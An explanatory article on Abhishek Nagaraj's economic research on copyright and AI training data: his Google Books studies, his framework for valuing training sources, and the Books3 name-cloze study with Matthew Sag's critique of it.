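# Abhishek Nagaraj on copyright and the training of generative AI

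## Copyright, fair use and Nagaraj's Google Books studies, to 2023

Abhishek Nagaraj is an economist at the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Data Innovation and AI Lab. In his early work on copyright, he measured what happened when Google scanned old magazines and library books and put them online. He has since turned to generative AI. The consultancy Charles River Associates presents him as an expert on copyright as it relates to AI systems in its profile *Abhishek Nagaraj*.

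Generative AI models produce text, images, music or video after learning patterns from very large collections of existing works, known as their training data. Much of that material is under copyright, and many owners have sued developers who used it without permission. The dispute is over whether developers may use the works freely, only under licence, or not at all. Nagaraj designed his two Google Books studies to answer other questions, but they measure how much reuse copyright prevents and how free copies affect sales of the original, both of which matter for this choice.

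### Copyright, fair use and the copying in training

Economists defend copyright by pointing to the cost of creative work. A novel may take years to write, but anyone can then copy it for almost nothing. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume from the U.S. Copyright Office, explains that without legal protection, copiers enter the market and competition drives the price down to the cost of one more copy, which is effectively zero for a digital file. The author may then never recover the fixed cost of writing the book, and some works that readers would have valued above their cost never appear. Copyright keeps copiers out for a time, so the owner can charge more than a copy costs to make.

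The higher price shuts out some readers. It also makes new works more expensive to create, because authors draw on existing ones. Lutes therefore treats copyright policy as a balance between the incentive to create and the cost of access, with time limits and fair use to limit the owner's market power. New technology keeps shifting that balance, as file sharing did for music.

Fair use is the U.S. defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Under the fair use section of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on exclusive rights*, courts must consider four factors:

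- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- the amount and importance of the part taken, compared with the whole work;
- the effect of the use on the work's value or its potential market.

In its report on the 1976 statute, the House committee noted that courts had never really defined fair use and had to decide each case on its own facts. Economic evidence bears mainly on the fourth factor. Google's book scanning led to one of the leading cases. In Chayes, Samuelson and Nagaraj's *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026), a transcript of a Berkeley panel, the law professor Pamela Samuelson explains why the appeals court sided with Google. Indexing books and showing short snippets served a very different purpose from the authors' own, Google could not index a book without copying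 all of it, and the snippets were too scattered to undermine the incentive to write.

Training a model also requires copies. A developer first downloads works, converts them to a usable format and assembles them into a dataset, then copies the dataset to fast storage for the training run. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, software then turns the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numerical values that hold what it has learned, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Repeated over large amounts of text, these adjustments produce a general model of language. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025), a law firm's summary,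 reports the Office's view that several of these steps could infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or a defence. Most developers without a licence rely on fair use, which U.S. courts began to apply to training in 2025.

### Baseball Digest on Wikipedia

Theory is unclear on whether strong copyright helps or hinders reuse. One school holds that broad rights encourage reuse because a clear owner can maintain the material and license it. Another stresses transaction costs, since people go without the material if finding the owner and agreeing on terms costs more than the use is worth. Nagaraj (2017) used an accident in the history of a baseball magazine to test the two views in *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, published in *Management Science* in 2018.

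In December 2008 Google Books put every back issue of *Baseball Digest* online, free to read, with the publisher's consent. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave publishers 28 years of protection, and they had to apply for another 28. The publisher of *Baseball Digest* never renewed any issue from before 1964, so those issues entered the public domain. Issues published from January 1964 onward received the second term automatically. An issue from December 1963 was therefore free to reuse by the time Google scanned it, while one from a month later was still under copyright. Readers could open both on the same website, and only the right to copy from them differed.

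Wikipedia stores every past version of its pages, which allowed Nagaraj to count citations to the magazine as they stood on December 1 of each year from 2004 to 2012. He grouped the citations by the year of the issue cited, from 1944 to 1984. A second sample followed the pages of 541 players who had been nominated for the Baseball Hall of Fame and had made their debuts in the same four decades. His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period:

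Citations(i,t) = α + β × Post(t) × OutOfCopyright(i) + γ(i) + δ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is a year of the magazine and t is a year on Wikipedia. Post equals one after 2008, and OutOfCopyright equals one for issues from before 1964. The terms γ and δ account for fixed differences between magazine years and trends common to all of them, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the additional gain that the out-of-copyright issues made once everyone could read the whole run online.

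Scanning helped both groups. In 2004 each averaged about 0.05 citations per magazine year; by 2012 the copyrighted issues averaged 10.3 and the free ones about 21. Nagaraj estimates β at 5.6 citations, or roughly 135 percent of the overall average of 4.2. The abstract describes this as copyright reducing citations "by up to 135%", which cannot be literally right because citations cannot fall by more than 100 percent. When he used the logarithm of citations, which gives less weight to a few heavily cited years, the gain was about 32 percent, and he recommends that figure as the more conservative one.

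There is good evidence that copyright caused the gap. The two groups moved together before the scanning. Citations also drop sharply at the legal boundary instead of declining gradually with the age of the issue. The 1963 issues gained about 51 citations between 2008 and 2012, while the 1964 issues gained about 17. Most of the effect appeared only around 2011, which might suggest another cause, but an experienced Wikipedia baseball editor told Nagaraj that he learned around then that the older issues were in the public domain and went looking for pictures.

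Pictures account for nearly all of the effect. By 2012 each free year of the magazine had 10 image citations on average, against fewer than 0.1 for each copyrighted year. For text the averages were 10.95 and 10.24, and the difference was not significant in the regression. Nagaraj's explanation is that editors can easily paraphrase an article but can't easily alter a photograph enough to avoid infringement. This limits how far the result applies to training on text, because Wikipedia's editors could take facts from a copyrighted article without copying it, while a developer ordinarily has to copy the article before a model can learn from it.

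The loss of material also seems to have limited readership. After the scanning, pages for players who debuted before 1964 gained about 20 more visits a month than pages for later players, or about 20 percent of the average of 101. Nagaraj is cautious about this estimate because his traffic data begin only in 2007, which makes it hard to check that traffic to the two groups had been moving in parallel.

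Less famous players gained most from the free material. Nagaraj ranked the players by all-star appearances and found almost no effect on images for the top half. These stars already had plenty of other sources. The estimated gain was 0.71 images in the third quarter, just short of statistical significance, and 0.47 in the bottom quarter. The difference between these two groups is uncertain, and even the less famous players were Hall of Fame nominees.

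The study measures the harm copyright does but not its benefit, which would be the magazines that exist because publishers expected protection. If *Baseball Digest* earned much from licensing its archive, free reuse could reduce what it publishes later. Nagaraj tried several times to ask the publisher about a licence and got no reply, which he took as a sign that such income was small. An editor willing to pay for a licence would presumably have got no reply either. The evidence is most useful for works that already exist, because a longer term can't induce anyone to write them. It also comes from only one magazine and one volunteer encyclopedia, although Nagaraj points out that commercial platforms such as YouTube and Apple's App Store enforce copyright as well.

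### Harvard's library books and the market for print

Both halves of the *Baseball Digest* archive were free to read, so comparing them cannot show how free reading affects sales. Nagaraj and Imke Reimers, an economist at Cornell University, studied that question using library books in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (2023). Authors and publishers had sued Google for scanning books, arguing that people would read online instead of buying, which economists call substitution. Google replied that search would lead readers to books they would otherwise never have found, an effect Nagaraj and Reimers call discovery. Both effects can occur at once, so data are needed to determine which is larger.

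Harvard's Widener Library supplied books to Google from 2005 to 2009. Google took them shelf by shelf, and the Harvard official in charge told Nagaraj and Reimers that nobody chose titles by subject or any other criterion, except that books in roman script went first. Similar books therefore went online years apart, depending on where they were shelved. Google borrowed each book under a special library code, so the loan records show approximately when it was scanned. Nagaraj and Reimers compared each title before and after its scan with titles that Google had not yet scanned or never would, controlling for fixed differences between books and for separate yearly trends in each part of the library.

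Their full sample includes 88,006 books borrowed at least once between 2003 and 2011, of which Google scanned 37,743. For 9,204 English titles with at least four loans, they also matched sales data from BookScan, which tracks about 85 percent of U.S. retail print book sales.

After a book was scanned, its loans at Harvard fell by about 5 percent, and the chance that anyone borrowed it in a given year fell by 6.1 percentage points. But sales of printed copies rose by 4.8 percent, and the chance of selling at least one copy in a year rose by 7.7 percentage points, an increase of nearly half. An earlier draft, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2019), put the sales gain at about 35 percent, which the published figure replaces.

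Nagaraj and Reimers attribute the contrast to the help readers already had in finding books. Harvard's borrowers had specialist librarians and a good catalogue, so online search added little for them and substitution was the stronger effect. Most book buyers had no such help. The explanation is plausible, though Harvard's borrowers may differ from ordinary buyers in other ways.

The results by popularity also point to discovery. About 92 percent of the titles had sold nothing in 2003 and 2004, and these made a small but clear gain. Titles that had sold between 1 and 500 copies in those years gained over 30 percent. For titles with more than 500 sales, the estimate was negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the study provides no evidence that free copies help books that already sell well.

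Publishers also used the scans. Scanning a title led to about two more new editions a year, almost all from independent publishers, which have fewer ways to find forgotten texts than large publishers do. These editions account for about half of the rise in sales. Prices did not noticeably change.

The main weakness of the design is its comparison group, because the books that Google never scanned were newer and still under copyright. Nagaraj and Reimers therefore dropped those books, compared only titles that Google scanned at different times, and found a gain of about 5 percent. A separate comparison of scanned and unscanned books that stood side by side on the shelf showed a gain of about 6 percent. The direction of the effect therefore looks secure for old and mostly obscure books.

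The dollar value of the gain is less certain. Nagaraj and Reimers estimate that a scan costing about $16 brought publishers some $3,750 per book, by applying a 5 percent gain to average sales of about 5,000 copies. But a few best-sellers, for which they found no gain, pull that average up. The median title sold no copies in nine years, so the typical benefit was probably far smaller.

Harvard was wary of legal challenges, so it let Google scan only books in the public domain, which for American books meant those published before 1923. Anyone could reprint these books without a licence, and hardly any of their authors can still have been alive. The additional sales brought money to publishers and booksellers, who owed no royalties on the text. The 4.8 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how free copies affect a living author's income, which matters because Nagaraj has since cited the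 result in the debate over AI. The gain in new editions would probably also be smaller for copyrighted books, because a publisher would first have to negotiate for the rights.

Two secondary results bear more directly on authors who still hold rights. When Google scanned an author's old book, sales of that author's later, copyrighted and unscanned books rose by about 11 percent. Because those later books were not free, the finding shows that free copies of one book can advertise others. Nagaraj and Reimers also looked at 11,166 recent books on Amazon and found that those with a feature for searching inside the text had over 200 more reviews than others by the same author. Publishers choose which books to include and may well choose the ones that sell, so search may not have caused the difference. Nagaraj and Reimers say only that free digital copies can raise sales. Google Books made it easy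 to find a book but inconvenient to read all of it, and they expect the balance between lost and added sales to change if the digital copy is a better substitute or the search is weaker.

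## His framework for training-data rules, 2024 to early 2025

By early 2024 Nagaraj was working directly on the rules for training data. The U.S. Copyright Office had convened a committee of economists, including his co-author Imke Reimers, to identify the most important economic questions about copyright and AI. The group held discussions and consulted technical experts for several months, then met for a one-day roundtable on January 23, 2024.

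The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) released the resulting volume on February 12, 2025. Lutes, the Office's chief economist, edited it. Each of the eight parts has a principal contributor, who summarised the group's discussions of one topic. Nagaraj is the principal contributor of Part 6 only, on developers' access to training data. The group wanted to show other economists what evidence policymakers would need, so the volume contains no policy recommendations. The Office takes no position on the ideas in the volume, and the participants don't necessarily share all of them.

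### What a source of data is worth

In Part 6, Nagaraj mainly asks how different access regimes would change the overall performance of generative models. Free use would help developers, at least in the near term, but could weaken the incentive to create. Strictly requiring permission could slow the technology. He expects the best policy to lie between these extremes but doesn't say where.

More data and better data generally improve a model, so developers would like access to all data, even if they train on only part of it. But each addition tends to help less, and some sources add more than others. Nagaraj therefore wants researchers to measure a source's marginal value, which is how much performance a model loses without it. For example, they could estimate how much worse a language model would be without the *New York Times* archive, and whether that loss would be larger than the loss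 from removing online restaurant reviews. He also wants to know how well a model can perform when trained only on public-domain works.

The loss depends partly on what the developer can use instead. Nagaraj imagines a rule under which developers must pay for newspaper archives but may use online discussion forums such as Reddit for free. The most a developer would pay for the newspapers is then

maximum fee = V(newspapers and forums) − V(forums alone)

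where V is the value of the finished model to the developer. To take invented figures, suppose the model is worth $100 million with both sources and $97 million with forums alone. All the newspapers together could then charge at most $3 million. If the model were worth only $60 million without them, they could ask for up to $40 million. The newspapers are the same in both cases, and only the quality of the replacement differs. A single newspaper is in a weaker position still, because the developer can also turn to its competitors. If the rule covered forums as well, newspapers could charge more, since developers would have lost their free alternative.

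Benchmark scores are a poor measure of V. In Lutes's volume, Nagaraj gives the example of an author who uses a chatbot to brainstorm and hardly cares if its grammar is a little muddled, while a film studio may need excellent output. If a public-domain model answers most people's prompts well, restricting copyrighted works would mainly affect rarer requests. The type of media may matter too. Nagaraj cites his *Baseball Digest* study, in which copyright limited the reuse of images far more than of text. He also suggests comparing Adobe's image generator Firefly, trained without potentially copyrighted images from outside Adobe's own stock, with rivals such as Midjourney, whose sources are less clear. Firefly shows that a developer can build such a model, but not how many uses it suits.

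### Whether strict rules favour large companies

Any copyright policy will help some developers more than others. In Part 6, open-source developers are those who publish their training data as well as their code. Copyright owners can therefore see which works these developers used, and a licence would have to let the developers pass those works on to anyone who wants to build on the model. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers and have little money for licences. Startups can buy licences, but they have less money than Google or OpenAI and probably less bargaining power against large owners. Big companies also have their own data, such as the billions of emails in Gmail. Nagaraj concludes that stricter limits on training data may favour rich incumbents and closed models. He asks for research on how large this effect would be and how valuable open models are.

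He had developed the point with two other economists in a 2024 working paper. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) start from a theory that who profits from an invention depends on whether the inventor can stop others from copying it and on who controls the complementary assets, meaning everything else a company needs to turn the invention into a product. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep rivals out for long, so they focus on the complementary assets and discuss six: computing power, systems for running models, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and user feedback. Because large companies control many of these assets, the three economists expect a few firms to dominate general-purpose models and startups mostly to build applications on top of them.

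Much of the useful training data, such as news articles, product reviews and forum posts, is "semi-public", meaning that anyone can read it but not necessarily reuse it. Azoulay and colleagues warn that if developers need licences for this data, perhaps only those with enough money and legal expertise will be able to assemble a large enough dataset.

Their own analysis also suggests that free data would not be enough to keep the market open. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would cost roughly $10 billion at retail. A startup that could train on every book for free would still lack those chips, as well as Gmail's data, which Google can keep private whatever copyright law allows.

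It is unclear how much licences would add to these costs. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. But on Nagaraj's reasoning, a licence fee depends on how well the developer can do without the work, not on the labour of writing it, so actual fees could be much lower.

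Small developers can also avoid much of the cost by adapting someone else's model. After the weights of Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023, startups and academic groups quickly built on them. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that by the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models these groups had introduced were based on Llama or its direct descendants. This route depends on a large company continuing to give its weights away, and Azoulay and colleagues think that might not last.

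Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have since spread widely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the numbers of open models and their creators have grown faster since 2023 than those of closed models and their creators. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, estimates in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4 percent of the money. Neither finding shows what a strict licensing rule would do. Developers can also publish a model's weights without disclosing its training data, so many of them avoid the scrutiny that worries Nagaraj.

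Developers who disclose their data have already faced copyright problems. Kandpal and colleagues recount that copyright complaints led to takedowns of the Pile, an earlier public dataset. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes one model trained on 2,657 articles and another trained on only the 1,431 with permissive licences. The developer released the second and kept the first private because the law on releasing such weights seemed unsettled. A company selling access to a closed model would not have had to reveal which articles it used. So far, the evidence that copyright risk handicaps open developers is stronger than the evidence that licence fees would keep startups out.

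Part of this handicap comes from uncertainty, which a clear ruling in either direction would reduce. Azoulay and colleagues propose that the Copyright Office issue guidance and that the U.S. solicitor general encourage the Supreme Court to hear a fair use case on AI, but they don't say how the Court should rule.

### Jaffe's four options

Adam Jaffe, an economist at Brandeis University, is principal contributor of Part 7 of Lutes's volume, which compares possible rules without choosing one.

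- **Free access.** All training would count as fair use. Development would be fastest in the near term, but owners would earn nothing from training. They could still sue if a model's output copied their work.
- **Full restriction.** Developers would need permission in future and would be liable for past copying. Statutory damages, which owners of registered works can claim without proving harm, could bankrupt some companies.
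- **Amnesty.** The law would forgive copying up to a certain date and require permission after it. Developers might have to pay into a fund for owners in return.
- **Blanket licence.** Congress would let developers use all works for a set fee, as it does for the streaming of sound recordings. Officials would have to choose the fee without a market price to guide them.

Free access could be best if new models are very valuable to society, training does little harm to owners, and transaction costs would prevent a licensing market from forming. Full restriction could be best under the opposite conditions.

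Nagaraj's question about marginal value helps assess the first condition. If models perform almost as well without restricted works, society loses little by restricting them. But developers would then pay little for those works, and many licences would not be worth negotiating, so owners might also gain little. The harm to owners needs separate evidence, because Part 6 covers only the developers' side.

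His question about types of developer matters most for amnesty, because companies that had already trained on unlicensed books would keep their models, while a new company would have to pay for the same books. Payments into a fund would reduce that advantage. A blanket licence could be easier on newcomers if the royalty were based on revenue, an option Jaffe considers. A startup would then owe nothing until it had sales, and the developers of a free model might never owe anything.

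Somebody would also have to divide the royalties among owners. Jaffe suggests using a work's sales revenue as a rough guide to its value in training. Measurements of marginal value could show whether this is a reasonable guide.

### Models trained without restricted data

Researchers have since run the kind of test Nagaraj asked for, training models with and without restricted works. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) studied websites that opt out by blocking AI companies' crawlers through a file called robots.txt. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every document from sites that blocked such crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and one using the reduced version.

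The rule they tested resembles the European Union's, which permits text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. Developers who bring general-purpose models to market in the EU from August 2, 2025 must have a policy for respecting these reservations. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), what counts as a reservation besides robots.txt is still unsettled.

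On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5 percent and the one trained without opted-out data averaged 42.8. This small lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, and on the other nine the model without opted-out data was behind by about 0.3 points on average. Fan and colleagues also trained a third model without the pages of 1,158 news publishers, and it averaged 42.6.

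This is close to Nagaraj's newspaper example, and it suggests that newspapers would have little bargaining power over a developer of such a model. Part of the reason is that other sites republish their articles. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words with an article from the *New York Times* website. Respecting opt-outs reduced the share only to 0.267 percent. So developers were replacing the newspaper partly with copies of its articles, and they would have fewer substitutes if a rule protected an article wherever it appeared.

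The models were also too small to show how much a leading developer would lose. On multiple-choice questions drawn from *Times* articles, the model trained on all the data scored 28.9 percent and the one that respected opt-outs scored 27.5 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, scored 89.8 percent. The model trained on all the data had learned so little from the *Times* that removing the newspaper's articles could not lower its score much. In 2025, Nagaraj studied the value of books to larger models, using a dataset of pirated books.

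Fan and colleagues found a consistent loss only in medicine. They further trained a model, which had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text, on another 100 billion tokens, with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out. With those pages, its score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news or science sites instead changed these two scores by at most 1.1 points. Medical publishers may therefore have more bargaining power than newspapers, at least with developers who want a model for medical use.

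An opt-out rule still leaves developers with a great deal of copyrighted text, because most sites had not blocked crawlers. Kandpal and colleagues tested a much stricter rule with the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection that includes only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. Its 30 sources include government documents, research papers, computer code, books from before 1929 and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. The researchers left out collections whose licence labels they didn't trust, since people often repost copyrighted works under a false licence.

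Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the collection, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. Another team trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile and reports in *Anchored Decoding* (2026) that it was the best open model of its size in the team's tests.

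These results weaken the argument that strict rules would shut out open developers, who could use this text without buying licences and publish all of it. However, both Llama models date from 2023, and leading developers have moved far beyond them. The comparison shows that a developer can build a useful small model from such text, but not how far a leading model would fall behind without copyrighted works.

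Free text is probably scarcer in smaller languages. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes an effort to assemble Dutch text covered by written consent or a permissive licence. In Norway, the culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors, so it asked the National Library to measure what copyrighted works contribute to language models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 17 models of 7 billion parameters each.

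Their basic dataset had 40 billion words and left out the books and newspapers that publishers control. The extended dataset included them and had 82 billion words. The main models all trained for the same number of steps, so they went through the basic dataset about three times or the extended one about twice. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance across 28 Norwegian language tasks. Some of the gain may have come from more varied text, because the extended dataset also had more foreign-language material.

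De la Rosa and colleagues gave the basic model 10,000 further training steps on each of nine selections to separate the effects of different types of work. Fiction seemed to make the model worse. But the fiction selection had 5.3 billion words and the nonfiction one 12.4 billion, so training presumably repeated the novels more often, which may have caused some of the decline. The test tasks included translation, summaries and factual questions but not story writing, where novels would be most likely to help. If the finding holds, Jaffe's idea of dividing royalties by sales would overpay popular novelists relative to what their books add to a general-purpose model. A company building a tool for writing fiction might value the same novels far more highly.

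## The 2025 study of pirated books and the dispute over it

Researchers can't afford to repeat such training experiments with a leading commercial model, and the companies that build these models rarely disclose what they trained on. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) instead tested finished models on thousands of books and compared the scores for books inside and outside a well-known pirated collection. Nagaraj was returning to his earlier question about a source's marginal value.

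Nagaraj and Stella Jia, his co-author at Berkeley, had no outside funding, but OpenAI gave them research credits that covered part of the work. They found the largest effects in OpenAI's models, so the credits are no obvious reason to doubt the results. EconPapers' *Details about Abhishek Nagaraj* lists the study only as a working paper. The draft of February 10, 2025 reports results for six models. Newer models have since replaced all six.

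### Books3 and the name cloze test

Books3 is a dataset of about 196,000 books. Shawn Presser took them from Bibliotik, a shadow library that distributes copyrighted works online without permission, and converted them into a format for training language models. He wanted to recreate the data that leading developers were presumably using. Jia and Nagaraj date this to October 2022, which must be a mistake, since the Pile already contained Books3 in 2020. Over 30,000 of the titles came from Penguin Random House and its imprints and 14,000 from HarperCollins. The full text is no longer publicly available, but the list of titles is.

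Jia and Nagaraj needed a score specific to a single book. They used a test called name cloze, which Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) had used in *Speak, Memory* to find out which of 571 works of fiction ChatGPT and GPT-4 knew. The tester takes a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains a single name, masks the name and asks the model to supply it. In a passage from *The Lightning Thief*, for example, someone pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the model has to answer "Grover". The passage gives almost no clue, so a correct answer suggests that the model has seen the text. One of the *Speak, Memory* researchers tried the test without outside help and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6 percent of the time.

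To build their sample, Jia and Nagaraj matched books from a large catalogue with their pages on Goodreads, a book review site. They took the full texts of 16,161 books from another shadow library, LibGen. After some losses in processing, 12,916 books remained, of which 6,349 were in Books3. They drew up to 100 random passages from each book and scored the book by the share of names the model got right.

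Jia and Nagaraj also changed the test, which Chang and colleagues had limited to fiction and to the names of people. They masked the names of places and organizations as well, and about 70 percent of the books whose genre they knew were nonfiction. A well-read person could probably guess some of those names, so the human score of zero doesn't apply to their version. Guessable names raise the models' average scores but don't by themselves create a gap between the two groups of books.

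### Publication year as an instrument

Comparing the two groups directly could mislead. If the books in Presser's collection were more popular, models would score better on them anyway, because popular books are widely quoted on the web. Ideally, an economist would pick books at random, let developers train only on those and then test the models on all the books, but that would cost far too much at commercial scale.

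Economists often use an instrumental variable in such cases. This is something that changes who receives a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome, so it works like a partial lottery. Jia and Nagaraj used the year a book was first published. Bibliotik's users had been much more active in some years than in others, and almost 14 percent of Books3 dates from 2013 and 2014 alone. For each year t the instrument is

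Share(t) = Books3 titles first published in year t ÷ all Books3 titles

Jia and Nagaraj first use Share(t) to predict the chance that a book was in Books3. They estimate that when a year's share is one percentage point higher, a book from that year is 7.7 percentage points more likely to be in the dataset. They then use this predicted chance, instead of actual membership, to explain the model's score, so the estimate relies only on differences in membership that follow from publication year.

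The method requires that publication year predict membership in Books3, which it clearly does, and that it affect scores only through Books3. No statistical test can fully confirm the second condition. Jia and Nagaraj concede that year could also matter through a book's popularity or quality, and they control for Goodreads reviews and ratings. With these controls, they see no reason why a book from 2018 should score differently from one from 2022, except that Books3 is more likely to contain the 2018 book.

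### Results by model and by popularity

| Model | Average correct names per 100 | Estimated gain from Books3 | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 2.8 | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 2.3 | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 1.3 | 8.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14 | 1.0 | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 1.1 | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.1 | Not distinguishable from zero |

Jia and Nagaraj estimate that a book's presence in Books3 raised its expected score with GPT-3.5 Turbo by 2.84 percentage points (a coefficient of 0.0284 on a scale from 0 to 1), or about 2.8 more correct names per 100 passages. That is a gain of 23.4 percent over the model's average of roughly 12 correct names. The percentage is large because the average is low, and the model still missed more than 80 names in every 100. Some of the smaller gains are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for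 Gemini runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 names per 100.

The result for Llama 8B shows a limit of the method. Jia and Nagaraj suggest that copyright owners could use it to check whether a developer probably trained on their work. But Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on Books3, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, so an owner who relied on the test would have wrongly cleared Llama 8B. A positive result is not conclusive either, because the models of a developer that had downloaded Bibliotik's books directly would probably show much the same pattern. Jia and Nagaraj call the link they found between the pirated data and the models indirect.

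Jia and Nagaraj also ran separate estimates for four groups of books, sorted by number of Goodreads reviews. The gain was larger for obscure books than for popular ones. Their explanation is that a model can learn about a popular book from summaries, reviews and other derivative texts, whereas an obscure book may have no substitute. For books with over 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect was negative, which would suggest that training on the full text made the models worse at recalling it. They call this result puzzling.

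### What the study implies for licences and fair use

Jia and Nagaraj say their results refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on a model's performance. They conclude that owners of unusual material should have more bargaining power. They hope estimates like theirs will help set prices, since buyers and sellers have no agreed way to value training data. Reddit was reportedly receiving about $60 million a year from Google for its content, while the academic publisher Taylor & Francis had licensed over 3,000 journals for about $10 million. Jia and Nagaraj concede that it is hard to turn their results into a dollar value.

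The conclusion about bargaining power fits Nagaraj's earlier reasoning that a developer will pay more for a work it can't replace. But it holds only if the developer wants what the work adds. A model that recalls a few more names from an obscure memoir may be worth no more to the company that sells it. The claim about single sources is also too broad, because the test covers only questions about the books themselves, not whether a model trained without Books3 would do worse at anything else.

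The study bears mainly on the third fair use factor, the amount of the work taken. Jia and Nagaraj think their method could help show whether a developer had used a book's whole text or only summaries from other websites. They do not say whether the use is fair, and they did not measure whether a model's answers replace sales of the book, which matters for the fourth factor. They say the name cloze score could be a rough proxy for substitution only under strong assumptions.

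### Sag's objection

Matthew Sag, a law professor who writes about copyright and AI, thinks the study is likely to mislead courts and policymakers. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* (2025), he points out that Chang and colleagues designed the name cloze test to detect memorization, a model's retention of specific passages or details. Jia and Nagaraj used the same test and called the result performance. People value language models because they can summarise, translate, draft and reason, and Sag sees no necessary connection between those abilities and recalling a masked name. In his view, one can learn "almost nothing" about general performance from the score. He adds that even a perfect instrument would not solve this problem, because it would yield only the effect of Books3 on name recall.

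Jia and Nagaraj had already conceded much of this. They describe the test as narrow, say more work is needed to connect it to general ability, and suggest adding tasks such as summarising a book. But the paper's title and abstract refer to "LLM performance" without that qualification, and Sag expects many readers to see only the abstract. He is right that the label is too broad. He also accepts that the study found a measurable trace of Books3 in what the models recall, so the disagreement is mostly about how broadly the finding applies. Jia and Nagaraj do not appear to have published a reply.

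There is some evidence that memorization helps with other tasks. Chang and colleagues found that GPT models were better at estimating when a book was first published, and how much time passes in a scene, for books they had memorized, but those tasks still concern the same books. The Norwegian experiment with books and newspapers is closer to what Sag has in mind, because its gains were on general language tasks.

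In a later article, quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026), Sag describes memorization and learning as closely connected. He argues that most serious attempts to stop models from retaining copyrighted expression would also reduce how much useful material they can learn. This is consistent with his criticism, because a model that recalls names very well may still be poor at drafting a letter, even if a developer can't easily separate memorization from learning.

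### Whether the comparison isolates Books3

Sag assumed for the sake of argument that the instrument works. There are reasons to doubt this that neither he nor Jia and Nagaraj explore.

Publication year may affect how much of a book's text is on the web. Chang and colleagues searched for exact ten-word strings from each novel and found that GPT-4 scored higher on books with more search results. The rank correlation between its scores and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. For a book from 2022, there was little time for quotations and fan pages to appear online before developers gathered their data, and some developers may have finished before it came out. It was also too new to be in Books3. Goodreads reviews measure a book's readership, not how much of its text is online, so controlling for them may not remove this difference.

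One of Jia and Nagaraj's checks suggests that the problem is serious, although they treat it as support. They compared scores for books from 2011 to 2020 with scores for all other books, regardless of whether the books were in Books3. Gemini got 3.3 more names right per 100 for that decade's books. If publication year mattered only through Books3, and Books3 helped all books equally, this gap could not exceed the effect of Books3, even if the dataset held every book from that decade and no others. But the estimated effect for Gemini was 1.1 names. The gap exceeded the estimated effect for all six models, and even Llama 8B did 1.1 names better on that decade's books. For GPT-3.5 the two were close, with a gap of 3.1 and an estimated effect of 2.8. Either Books3 helped some books far more than others, or publication year affected scores in some other way.

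This could also explain the negative effect for the most popular books. The sample includes classics, and because Books3 holds few titles from any one year of the nineteenth century, the instrument gives them a low probability of being included. Yet in tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 got 24.4 percent of names right for novels from before 1923 and only 3.3 percent for later bestsellers. Among popular books, the years with a low share of titles in Books3 therefore probably have some of the highest scores, which would make inclusion in Books3 appear to lower scores. The same distortion could account for part of the difference between popular and obscure books, so the evidence that obscure books gain most is weaker than it appears.

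A separate problem is that the comparison books all came from LibGen, so any developer who had downloaded LibGen could have trained on them too. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, economists who discussed the study on their podcast, quote a summary of a class action in which authors and publishers alleged that Anthropic had used books from LibGen as well as Books3. Cognella (2026), a publisher suing Meta, alleges that Meta took vast quantities of copyrighted material from shadow libraries. These allegations matter to the study only because they bear on whether the models had seen the comparison books.

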